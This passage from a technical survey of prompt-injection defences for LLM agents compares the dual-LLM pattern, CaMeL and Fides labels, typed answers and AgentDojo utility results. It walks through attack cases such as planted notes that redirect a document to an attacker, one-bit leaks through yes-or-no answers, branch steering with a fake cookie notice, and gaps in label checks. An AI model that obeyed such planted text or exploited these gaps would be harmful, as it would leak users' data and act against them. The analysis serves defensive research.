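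However, the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of users. With ten users there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible reader sets, and two integrity levels double that to 2,048 labels. In *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow*, Algehed and Flanagan (2021) warn of this growth and study how to reduce it by switching to lattices with fewer runs. Copies of a language model may also disagree, so the user could read about one total while the accountant receives another.

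More importantly, multi-execution reproduces a program's normal behaviour only if the program was already secure. The copy that may book meetings would never receive the email asking for one, and the copy that answers outsiders would never have access to the calendar. Costa and colleagues' objection holds for these tasks, because the user wants the influence that noninterference rules out.

Dongol proposes a definition that accepts such tasks. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart by interacting with it could also tell them apart by interacting with the reference agent, perhaps by sending a different email. The calendar assistant passes when a planted instruction makes it send the availability, because a genuine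 meeting request would have revealed the same information. An assistant fails if an attacker can get it to add a password-reset code.

Dongol explains a weakness in the definition. If the reference agent tells an attacker only whether a guess at a secret is right, the definition also accepts an injection that discloses the whole secret at once, because for any two secrets, some guess tells them apart. The definition also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, which excludes agents whose model chooses every call.

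### Which influence the context label covers

The gap in explicit secrecy concerns confidentiality. For integrity, the basic planner tracks more than copied text, because it also applies the context label to the choice of tool. If an email leads the model to book the Friday meeting, the booking is untrusted and the check blocks it, even though every word in the entry came from the user.

In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a poisoned search result describes a made-up compliance procedure, and the agent sends the material it has collected to an outside address instead of passing it to the usual tool. The paper says that such an attack leaves no "data footprint" at the sink, and that tracking variables and paths does not reveal whether the agent would have made the call without the poisoned text. The basic planner treats the call as untrusted either way, because the search result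 is in the history.

Other systems label mainly the data that an action delivers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime that checks where data came from and who may receive it, but does not claim to prevent untrusted text from changing a model's plan.

The context label does not cover calls that the model decides not to make. An email might persuade an agent that an invoice has already been paid, so the agent finishes without paying it and the policy has no call to check. Inaction can also reveal private facts. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent asked to clean up a list of genuine and invented records reveals which are genuine by refusing to delete them.

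Untrusted text can also influence an agent when a developer relaxes the label on a choice. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may allow a consequential action based on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because the text then contributes only one bit. In the meeting task, that bit determines whether the agent books the meeting, so whoever wrote the email controls that decision.

A single bit can also leak secrets, as one of Dongol's test cases shows. A separate model answers a question about untrusted content, with the user's private notes also in its input. The agent's plan then sends the attacker the constant 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Each constant is public and passes the check, but a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the notes. The case models the normal mode of CaMeL, an agent design that tags values and checks the tags before each call. CaMeL's strict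 mode, which tags values with the conditions that led to them, is meant to close this channel, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work.

### The cost of tracking more flows

Staicu and colleagues measured what tracking implicit flows adds in 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. Tracking explicit flows alone detected all the integrity problems. Detecting some privacy problems, such as scripts that identify a user's browser from its fonts, required tracking observable implicit flows, but none required tracking hidden ones. The share of assignments that wrote a value labeled sensitive was 45.4% smaller on average with explicit flows alone than with observable implicit flows included.

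Some of the extra labels have little to do with security. In one program, the type of an attacker's query decides whether the code creates an object with constant fields. A tracker that tracks implicit flows marks those constants as untrusted. If the program later executed one of them as code, the tracker would raise an alarm, even though the attacker could decide whether the constant ran but could not change its contents.

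These results give only weak support for ignoring implicit flows in agents. Most of the programs were buggy but not malicious. Implicit flows did matter in the privacy scripts, which were the programs that might have been written with malicious intent. An agent's code may also be written without malicious intent, but a prompt injection lets an outsider suggest what the agent should do next. Agents also normally choose tools based on what they have just read.

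A tracker that follows only copied text would label the Friday booking trusted, and an attacker could exploit this under-tainting by asking for actions that need no copied words. To cover every possible influence, a tracker has to taint each decision the model makes after reading the email. It then over-taints the ledger total, which the email did not affect.

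## Hiding untrusted values and asking limited questions about them

Once a stranger's email enters a model's input, all the model's later decisions count as untrusted, so one remedy is to keep the email out of the input. The surrounding program can store the email and give the model only a name for it, such as `$VAR1`, so that the agent can still work with the text. For example, the model can instruct the program to forward `$VAR1` without access to its contents.

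### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and has access to the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that carries messages between the models, runs the tools and stores the variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

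1. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary on the user's screen.

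An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but the model that reads the instruction has no tools to carry it out.

The quarantined model's output must never reach the privileged model, with one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model. Fides later built on this exception.

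Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also manipulate a summary to try to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reports a further flaw found by researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant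 then makes the calls the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

Hiding a value keeps it from changing which tools the agent calls, but the value can still be false. It therefore needs a label that the system checks before a tool uses the value.

### CaMeL's plan and interpreter

The Google DeepMind researchers added such a check in CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its planner reads only the user's request and turns the whole task into a program before the agent has opened any file or email. The program is in a restricted version of Python. For the user who wants the ledger total sent to the accountant and the supplier's email read, it could look like this:

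```
ledger = read_ledger("this month")
email = latest_email("supplier")
send_email(to=ACCOUNTANT, body=ledger.total)
show_user(email.body)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which variables derive from which others. It tags each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against that tool's policy. A policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. Bob's address would fail because it derives from the meeting notes, and the system could then ask the user to approve the message.

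CaMeL removes the main cause of over-tainting in the basic planner, which is that every model call takes the entire history as input. The third line of the program uses the ledger total and the accountant's address. The interpreter detects that it doesn't use `email`, just as an ordinary taint tracker detects that `y = b + c` doesn't use `d`. The total therefore stays trusted even though the agent fetched the email first. The program is trusted too, because the model that wrote it received only the trusted request as input.

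When the plan needs information from an untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This call mixes its inputs like any other model call, so the interpreter has to treat the answer as derived from all of them, but the inputs are now one question and one email instead of everything the agent has read.

The program can't change during the run, but it can contain `if` statements. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that call one another, explains that untrusted data can determine which existing branch runs but can't add new ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) separates two guarantees on this basis. Control-flow integrity means every action the agent takes belongs to the plan derived from the user's request. Data-flow integrity means untrusted data can't influence which branch the agent takes or set the security-critical arguments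 of its actions. CaMeL's fixed plan provides control-flow integrity, but its protection against false data depends on the policies written for the tools.

Writing every branch in advance is manageable when tools return predictable data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and compared their plans with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. The AgentDojo plans averaged 52 lines and fewer than four branches. The computer-use plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

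A planner can write a branch in advance for a cookie banner that a website may show, but not for actions determined by the contents of a to-do list in a file it hasn't read. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides.

### How Fides decides what to hide

Fides queries its planning model again after every tool result, so the plan can develop during the run. Costa and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 6 of their paper. Like the basic planner, the Fides planner keeps a conversation history with its context label ℓ_h, but it also keeps a separate memory for variables.

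When a tool returns a value v with the label ℓ, a function called HIDE processes it as follows:

1. If ℓ ⋢ ℓ_h, so that adding v to the history would raise the context label, the planner stores v in memory with its label. Only a new variable name enters the history.
2. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ_h and v is a list or an object with several fields, the planner applies the same test to each part.
3. Otherwise v itself enters the history.

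In all three cases the context label stays the same, because the planner keeps out anything that would raise it. If a mail tool marks a message's arrival time as trusted and its body as untrusted, the model sees the time and a name in place of the body. Willison's design would have hidden both the time and the body. If the context is already untrusted, Fides shows the body too, provided the body's reader set adds no restriction.

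When the model requests a tool call, the EXPAND function replaces each variable name in the arguments with the value and label stored under that name. The choice of tool and any argument the model wrote itself carry the label of the model's output, while expanded arguments keep their own labels. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. This distinction made no difference with the basic planner.

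This rescues the ledger example. Suppose that the ledger tool returns the month's total as a separate field.

| Step | What enters the history | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | The request | (T, everyone) |
| The agent reads the ledger | The name `#total` | (T, everyone) |
| The agent reads the email | The name `#email` | (T, everyone) |
| The model asks to send `#total` | The request for the call | (T, everyone) |

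The planner hides the total because the total's reader set, {user, accountant}, is more restrictive than "everyone". When the agent sends the message, the choice of tool is labeled (T, everyone) and the expanded total is labeled (T, {user, accountant}). The call satisfies both halves of the policy because everything in it is trusted and the accountant is a permitted reader. The order in which the agent reads the ledger and the email no longer matters. The email also keeps its original readers, the user and the supplier, because the agent's request for it can no longer be influenced by a ledger figure.

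The label on a tool's result includes the labels on its arguments, so the mail tool's confirmation inherits the total's reader set and the planner hides the confirmation too. If the algorithm is followed exactly, the model can't see whether its message was sent. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues created variables only to protect integrity, which avoids the problem here but lets confidential data into the history.

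HIDE can also disclose more than it appears to. In one run in the paper, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. The channel names and messages are untrusted, so the model sees only variable names, but it can still see how many there are. One channel returns an empty list, and the agent adds Alice to it without opening any variables.

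That is an efficient solution, but anyone who can post messages can change the counts and so affect which channel Alice joins. The agent treats the length of the list as trusted, although outsiders determine it. This under-tainting comes from how the tool's output was labeled, not from Algorithm 6. A developer could prevent it by labeling the whole list as untrusted, and the model would then see one variable name in place of the list.

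### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues compare planners on three requests: forward the top three emails to someone on Slack, summarise them and send the summary, and create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. Under their informal policy, a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. The policy applies to the model's decision, not to the text that EXPAND fills in afterwards.

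| Planner | Forward the emails | Summarise and send | Book a meeting if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Blocked at the send | Blocked at the send | Blocked at the booking |
| Variables only | Completes the task | Has to open the emails, then blocked at the send | Has to open the emails, then blocked at the booking |
| Variables and a quarantined model | Completes the task | Completes the task | Can't see the answer it needs |
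| Variables, a quarantined model and typed answers | Completes the task | Completes the task | Completes the task if the policy accepts an untrusted Boolean |

Forwarding emails only requires passing them by reference. The planner calls the mail tool, gets a variable, and passes that variable as the message text. Summarizing the emails requires a model to read them, so the planner gives the variable to the quarantined model and receives the summary in a second variable.

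In *SPA* (2026), a more recent design, the quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan. It receives only a question and the values needed to answer it, and it must return a single object in a prescribed format. It can report failure if the format allows.

The meeting request is harder because the emails determine whether the agent should make the final call at all. A quarantined model can find out whether someone has asked for a meeting, but its answer goes into another variable that the planner can't read. Fides gets around this in five calls:

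1. Read the three emails, which the planner stores as variables.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and restrict its answer to true or false.
3. Inspect the answer, which puts the single word "true" or "false" into the history.
4. If the answer is true, ask the quarantined model for the date, time and participants in the format the calendar tool expects.
5. Call the calendar tool with the variable that holds those details.

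The history now contains untrusted data, so the booking still breaks the informal policy unless a developer exempts yes-or-no answers, as Costa and colleagues suggest.

They use the difference between these requests to classify tasks. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the agent's data is d, leaving out queries to the model. Let D be the set of all data the agent might find. The task is data-independent if

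⋂ { ⟦t⟧(d) | d ∈ D } ≠ ∅

or in words, if at least one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turns out to be. Otherwise it is data-dependent. Forwarding the emails is data-independent as long as a reference to a variable counts as the same argument whatever the variable holds. Booking the meeting is data-dependent, because without a request the right course is to stop.

A planner that can't look inside its variables can solve only data-independent tasks, apart from lucky guesses and shortcuts such as counting list items. The share of tasks this excludes varies widely by application. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

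### Answers with a limited capacity

The software that runs the quarantined model restricts its answers through constrained decoding, which permits only tokens that fit a given schema. If the schema is a Boolean, a planted instruction can change the answer from false to true but can't add any text to it.

Fides records the restriction in the label. A full label has the form (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is a type. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

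Boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string

An enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, such as "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" or "forward the email". The join works on each half separately:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

This lets a policy make the exception for an untrusted Boolean but not for an untrusted string.

A choice among k options can carry up to log₂ k bits, so a Boolean can carry 1 bit and a choice among eight options can carry 3. If a planner uses five eight-option answers in a run, they can carry up to 5 × 3 = 15 bits. The answers have 8⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, so an attacker who controls all five can choose among up to 32,768 paths for the agent.

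The join in Fides does not add up these amounts. Costa and colleagues don't discuss repeated answers, but the consequence follows from the definition of a join. The least restrictive label that covers x and x is x itself, so

Boolean ⊔ Boolean = Boolean

however many Booleans the planner has inspected. Suppose an agent goes through 200 emails and asks one yes-or-no question about each. The answers can carry 200 bits, yet their combined type is still Boolean, and a policy meant to allow one bit of untrusted influence allows all 200.

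Taken literally, the formula also errs in the other direction. Joining a trusted string with an untrusted Boolean gives

(T, string) ⊔ (U, Boolean) = (U, string)

which is the label of an untrusted string. An agent that has read a page of trusted text and one untrusted bit would be restricted as if it had read the stranger's whole email. A developer can avoid this by giving trusted data the lowest type whatever its real form, so that the type measures only the untrusted part.

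A label that held the set of untrusted answers used so far would fix both problems. Joining two labels would take their union, as with sets of possible authors. Trusted text would add nothing, two uses of the same answer would count once, and a policy could sum the answers' capacities and limit the total. But label creep would return in a milder form, because a long run would eventually reach the limit.

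Even a correct count of bits would not measure harm, because one bit is enough to decide whether the agent pays an invoice, while 15 bits might only determine the order of a reading list. Limiting each answer also doesn't ensure that the answers are safe together. Similarly, *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, doesn't guarantee that a later combination of values is appropriate, even if a person entered or approved each one.

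Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well typed answers work in practice. The best evidence on that comes from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, in which Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents whose quarantined model may pass the privileged model only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list.

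Their shopping agent judges products by customer reviews, any of which may contain an attack. The quarantined model gives each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That leaves 11 × 11 = 121 possible answers, or just under 7 bits per review. The privileged model then uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. Their calendar agent reduces a correspondent's emails to a list of suggested time slots and keeps the description of the meeting in a variable.

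The third agent fixes software bugs. A bug report is free text from a stranger, and it's hard to predict which parts will matter. The quarantined model reads the report and explores the code, then returns a bug category, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role chosen from a fixed list. A planner that has never seen the report uses these to write three possible repair plans in plain language. A separate model that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.

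A model with clean input writes all the text, and the tainted model just selects from it. The agent benefits from the tainted model's detailed reading of the report, but the choice among three plans carries only about 1.6 bits.

Jacob and colleagues argue that integers can't convey instructions. This is true of a score from 0 to 10, but an integer of unlimited length can encode any text, just as a computer stores text as numbers. They limit the length of lists to prevent attacks that rely on decoding, and a designer would have to limit the size of each number for the same reason.

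Jacob and colleagues also describe the resulting patches as guaranteed to be safe. The guarantee covers injected instructions, but a false bug report could still point the agent to a working password check and label it as the source of the bug. They exclude such misleading inputs from the threats they consider.

### Choosing what to reveal before reading it

Typed questions work well when the user's request determines what to ask, as in the meeting task. If the request is instead "Read the supplier's email and deal with whatever it raises", the planner has to guess what the email might be about. It could ask whether the delivery is late and miss a notice that the goods have been recalled. It could add a "something else" option, but that answer would show only that it had asked the wrong questions.

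A planner may act on partial information. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the trusted amounts and dates, but the description of each payment remained in a variable. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The run completed the task without breaking any policy, but Costa and colleagues count it as a success that came from an incorrect decision by the model.

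The Fides paper suggests telling planners about labels and policies so that they can avoid needless violations. A later paper with several of the same authors, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), presents such a planner, Prudentia, which runs on top of Fides. Prudentia gives its model the current context label and includes each tool's policy in the tool's description. Before the model opens a variable, it is meant to call a planning tool, where it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. This could lead the agent to send the ledger total before it opens the supplier's email, for instance.

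However, Kolluri and colleagues concede that an agent can't anticipate the labels on results it hasn't fetched yet, so it can only make a best effort. It can't see what a hidden text contains either. Better planning can reduce how often an agent opens a variable unnecessarily or too early, but it doesn't help when the agent has to read the text to find out what to do.

### When the answer needs several sources

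Variables keep sources separate only until a task needs to combine them. In the harder version of the ledger example, the user wants the accountant to receive the total minus any amount the supplier disputes. The planner can pass both variables to the quarantined model and ask for the result. Fides labels the answer with the join of the context label and the labels on both variables, which gives (U, {user}). Both policies then block the message, as they did in the basic planner.

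Here the label is accurate, because the figure depends on both the ledger and the email. Extracting the disputed amount as a number and leaving the subtraction to ordinary code would limit what a planted instruction can do, but the supplier would still influence the figure. Restricting the amount to a number also leaves the reader set unchanged, so the accountant would still need permission to learn something from the supplier's email.

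The same happens whenever an output draws on many sources, as in a market report based on twenty web pages and an internal forecast. The quarantined model can write the report without affecting the planner, but the report carries the labels of all twenty-one sources. Because the quarantined model is itself a language model, these include the labels of pages that made no difference to the text. Hiding untrusted values moves the over-tainting from the agent's whole history to a single call, where it does less damage, but doesn't improve the tracking inside that call.

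If the planner stops asking questions about a variable containing free text and opens it, the text enters the history with its full label. From then on, the agent is as restricted as the basic planner. If the user has not agreed to trust the contents, Prudentia opens all variables at once, on the grounds that hiding the rest no longer brings any benefit. That is true for an integrity label with two values, which can't get worse than U, but not for reader sets, because each additional document can exclude more people. Alternatively, the agent can read the text in an isolated child context, which *APPA* (2026) creates on demand.

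### Permitted answers that are false

A schema guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. For the dual-LLM pattern, Dongol assumes that the attacker can choose the quarantined model's answers, and that those answers may depend on everything in the model's input. This assumption is pessimistic for any particular model but right for a guarantee. It is also a reason to keep secrets out of any query that contains untrusted text, unless the question requires them.

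In another run from the Fides paper, a user asks the agent to check the reviews and ratings of a hotel in Paris and to book a room if the rating is above 4. The planner hides the reviews, opens a variable that contains only the word "true", and makes the reservation. An instruction planted in a review might have produced the same "true" for a hotel rated 2. The user would have had a bad hotel, but the planted text could not have changed which hotel was booked or for what dates, since these came from the request.

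The consequences are worse when the hidden value also supplies the target of the action. In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an attacker uses false observations to send an agent down an existing branch of its plan. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan includes a routine step for closing such notices, so when the quarantined vision model reports the position of the fake one, the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

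Their experiments left out the data-flow policies of CaMeL and Fides. They argue that such policies are hard to apply to a click, whose effect depends on what is on the screen. They tested other defences, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code or asking a second model to verify the click's position. These checks are probabilistic, so they can't provide the kind of guarantee that the fixed plan gives for control flow.

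An attacker can influence an agent without planting anything that resembles an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for cases in which the agent has to read untrusted data to make a decision, such as reviewing a paper or ranking products, and the data sways the decision. It proposes requiring that the decision depend only on the content relevant to the task. Labels can't enforce this, because the relevant and manipulative parts of a product description come from the same seller and have the same label.

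Some designs limit the damage without detecting the falsehood. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent takes the median of the support scores that reviews give a product. If four honest reviews give scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a fraudulent one gives 10, the median is 3 with or without the fifth score. This protects against one fraudulent review, but not against someone who can post a majority of the reviews.

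Costa and colleagues reply that developers can choose a stricter policy where false values matter. For example, an email might instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and a rule that requires trusted arguments would stop the agent from sending it. But the same rule would stop every honest summary of untrusted emails, so the agent would do no better on the summarising task than it did with the basic planner. Developers can apply the strict rule only to selected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and accept the risk of false text elsewhere. For replies to the user, Costa and colleagues propose displaying the untrusted label next to the text.

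### Instructions that the user wants the agent to follow

In some tasks, the untrusted document is supposed to control the agent, so the more closely the agent follows it, the more control its author has. For example, a user might ask the agent to complete today's items in a to-do app or to pay bills as a file describes, and each entry may call for a different tool and different arguments. A planner could give the quarantined model a list of all permitted actions and ask it to choose one after another, but whoever wrote the document would still be directing the agent, within the limits of that list.

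Many AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions. Once the agent has read the file, the policy stops it from scheduling a payment or changing the user's details. Costa and colleagues describe these failures as intended. Given the labels, they are right, because the policy exists to stop an agent from paying whatever an untrusted file tells it to pay. But the policy also blocks harmless tasks when the user wrote the file or knows and trusts its author.

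When a task requires the agent to follow instructions in a file, a better way of hiding data can't help, because hiding the file's contents stops them from influencing the planner. Someone has to decide that the file may direct the agent. Prudentia lets the agent ask the user to endorse a document when it opens the variable containing it, so one decision about an email listing ten tasks can replace ten separate approvals.

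## What label checks cost on benchmark tasks

A label check is meant to stop a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file, but on a benchmark, stopping it also counts as a failed task. Costa and colleagues measured how many legitimate tasks an agent fails for this reason on AgentDojo, the source of the banking examples.

### How the test worked

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 20 in travel booking, 16 in a bank account and 21 in Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used also has 36 injection tasks, each of which sets a goal for an attacker. To measure security, they paired every user task with every injection task from the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in the data. They used the Tool Knowledge attack, which assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools and can spell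 out which calls to make. They measured utility, the share of user tasks completed, with and without attacks, and averaged every figure over five runs.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024; o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The researchers wrote the instructions on handling variables by trial and error on workspace tasks with GPT-4o, then reused them everywhere else. This may have somewhat improved Fides's results on workspace tasks.

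AgentDojo has no security labels, so they had to be added. A field was labeled untrusted if at least one injection task planted text in it. For example, if any attack used the body of an email, the bodies of all emails were labeled untrusted.

This rule favours the security result because the labels cover every place where the benchmark attacks, whereas real developers don't know in advance where an attacker will write. The rule also helps utility, since fields that no attack uses stay trusted. For example, the amounts and dates of bank transactions are trusted, although anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount. Elsewhere the rule is stricter than a real system needs to be. A mail server can authenticate senders, but the rule treats an email from a colleague like one from a stranger. In one workspace task, the agent failed to return the right password-reset link because it couldn't tell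 trusted senders from untrusted ones.

The policies were more lenient than the two basic rules in the same paper. For 21 of the 27 guarded tools, including those that move money, delete files and reserve hotels, only the decision to call the tool had to be trusted, regardless of the labels on the arguments. Calls to five tools that send or save text, such as email and Slack messages, passed if the decision was trusted, or if every recipient was allowed to read the text and it contained no untrusted link. Only the tool that adds participants to a calendar event had to meet both conditions.

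These policies would not stop the attack on Bob's address described earlier. The agent could still send Bob's document to an address planted in the meeting notes, as long as the notes stayed in a variable. The utility figures for Fides therefore show how much utility is lost by protecting the agent's decisions, but not how much would be lost by also protecting the values it passes on.

A blocked call did not end the run in these experiments. The planner received a message about the violation and could try something else.

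### Results with GPT-4o

The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column counts successful attacks, excluding cases Costa and colleagues considered misjudged or harmless.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
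| Variables only, no checks | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 46.5 | 0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 | 0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Label checks halve the basic planner's average score. With checks, it completes about half as many workspace tasks, more than 60% fewer banking tasks and nearly 80% fewer Slack tasks. Travel is the exception because many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after an untrusted read, as long as no confidential data leaks. The apparent rise in the travel score from 70.0 to 73.0 is within the normal variation between runs.

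With checks on, Fides beats the basic planner by about 8 points. Weighting the settings by their number of tasks widens the gap to about 11 points (52% against 41%), because Fides does well in the large workspace setting. In travel, however, Fides does much worse. The policy would have allowed most calls there anyway, so hiding data added work for the model and brought little benefit.

The zeros in the last column differ from AgentDojo's scoring, which counted 3 successful attacks against Fides with checks and 20 against the basic planner with checks (though the paper's figures for the four settings add up to only 18). Costa and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand. In some, the agent requested a forbidden call and the benchmark recorded a success, even though the policy then blocked the call. In others, the attacker got the agent to do something the policy permits, such as creating a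 calendar event with no other participants. The rest changed only the text shown to the user, for instance by making the agent praise a particular hotel.

The first group consists of scoring errors. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents an agent design called TACIT, reports a similar error. An agent booked the hotel the user wanted and quoted its reviews, but the benchmark counted this as a successful attack because a planted review mentioned a rival hotel. The other two groups are attacks that worked but that the policies were never meant to stop. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policies, which is what a correct implementation should guarantee.

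Checks also lower benchmark scores by less when there are attacks. The basic planner without checks falls from 84.3% to 72.0% under attack because planted instructions divert it from the user's task. Fides with checks stays at 50%, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 22.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

The Fides paper says in its introduction that, with checks switched off, the mechanism for hiding and revealing data lowers utility by only 6.3% compared with the basic planner. The difference in the table above is 23.7 points. The introduction doesn't name the model behind the 6.3% figure, but the paper's fourth finding shows that it is o1.

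The averages for the two models show how much the cost depends on the model:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Fides, no checks | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Fides, with checks | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| Basic, with checks | 41.9 | 44.4 |

Moving from the unprotected basic planner to Fides with checks lowers the benchmark score by 34 points with GPT-4o. About 24 of those points are lost because the model has to work with variables, before any check blocks anything. With o1, the score drops by 23 points, about 6 from the variables and about 17 from the checks.

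A better model thus removes most of the first cost but not the second. It also helps the basic planner little. With checks on, that planner gains less than 3 points from o1, as expected, because it labels decisions the same way regardless of their quality.

### Why the tasks fail

A task can fail under label checks because a label covers too much, because the policy correctly rejects an accurate label, or because the model makes a mistake. Costa and colleagues sort all the tasks by what a planner needs to solve them, which limits how many failures each cause could account for, but they don't count failures by cause.

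| Setting | Variables are enough | Needs a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

The basic planner lost 38 points to label checks in the workspace, where only 5% of the tasks are data-dependent. Even if the checks stopped all of those tasks, at least 33 points must have come from tasks where a planner could have chosen the right calls before reading anything. The agent's decisions on these tasks didn't need the untrusted text but still got its label, which is over-tainting. The same subtraction gives at least 17 points in banking and 30 in Slack. These figures are rough because they come from averages over repeated runs, but they suggest that over-tainting caused much of the basic planner's loss, and nearly all of it in the workspace.

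The remaining losses in banking and Slack could be cases where the label check was right to block the agent, as it was on the banking tasks that tell the agent to follow instructions in a file.

Costa and colleagues inspected the failures of Fides with GPT-4o and concluded that most of them occurred as intended. This seems inconsistent with their own classification of the tasks. Fides with checks failed about 47 of the 97 tasks, but only about 20 are data-dependent, and they say that an ideal planner would complete all the others under these policies. Their explanation fits the banking tasks, where between 7 and 8 failed and 7 are data-dependent, but not the workspace tasks, where about 16 failed and only 2 are data-dependent.

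Most of the other failures must therefore be the model's errors. GPT-4o mixed up variable names and used the quarantined model correctly only in some runs. In one Slack task, it unnecessarily requested a list of channels when the user had already named the channel, and the list's untrusted label then restricted what it could do.

With o1, Fides comes closer to its limit. It completes 56.2% of banking tasks, exactly the share that is data-independent, and 54.3% of Slack tasks out of a possible 57.1%. It completes 64.5% of workspace tasks out of a possible 95%, but o1 completed only 70% of them without protection.

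Some of the successes are doubtful too. No travel task is solvable with variables alone, yet with GPT-4o the variables-only planner completed 43% of them. Costa and colleagues attribute such results to lenient scoring, tasks where doing nothing is the right answer, and guesses. In travel, the planner sometimes picked the highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings. In banking, when asked to find the price of a New Year's gift, it guessed that the gift was the only payment made on 1 January.

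The same planner completed 2% of travel tasks with o1. Its average over the four settings fell from 46.5% to 18.1%, although the text of the paper says it performed well. The low score is more believable, because on average only 21% of tasks are solvable with variables alone. The developer's instructions told this planner to stop if it needed to see hidden data, and o1 may have followed them more often. Some of the 41% that Fides scored in travel with GPT-4o could also be luck.

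The policies in these tests ignored the labels on arguments, and *SPA* gives an idea of the effect of checking them. In its main configuration, label checks cut AgentDojo utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of trials ended at a failed check, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted arguments. In those cases the labels were correct, and the strict policy caused the loss of utility. The security gain was small in absolute terms. Only four attacks succeeded without the checks, all in banking, and none of 949 succeeded with them.

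### Reruns and the problem of comparing them

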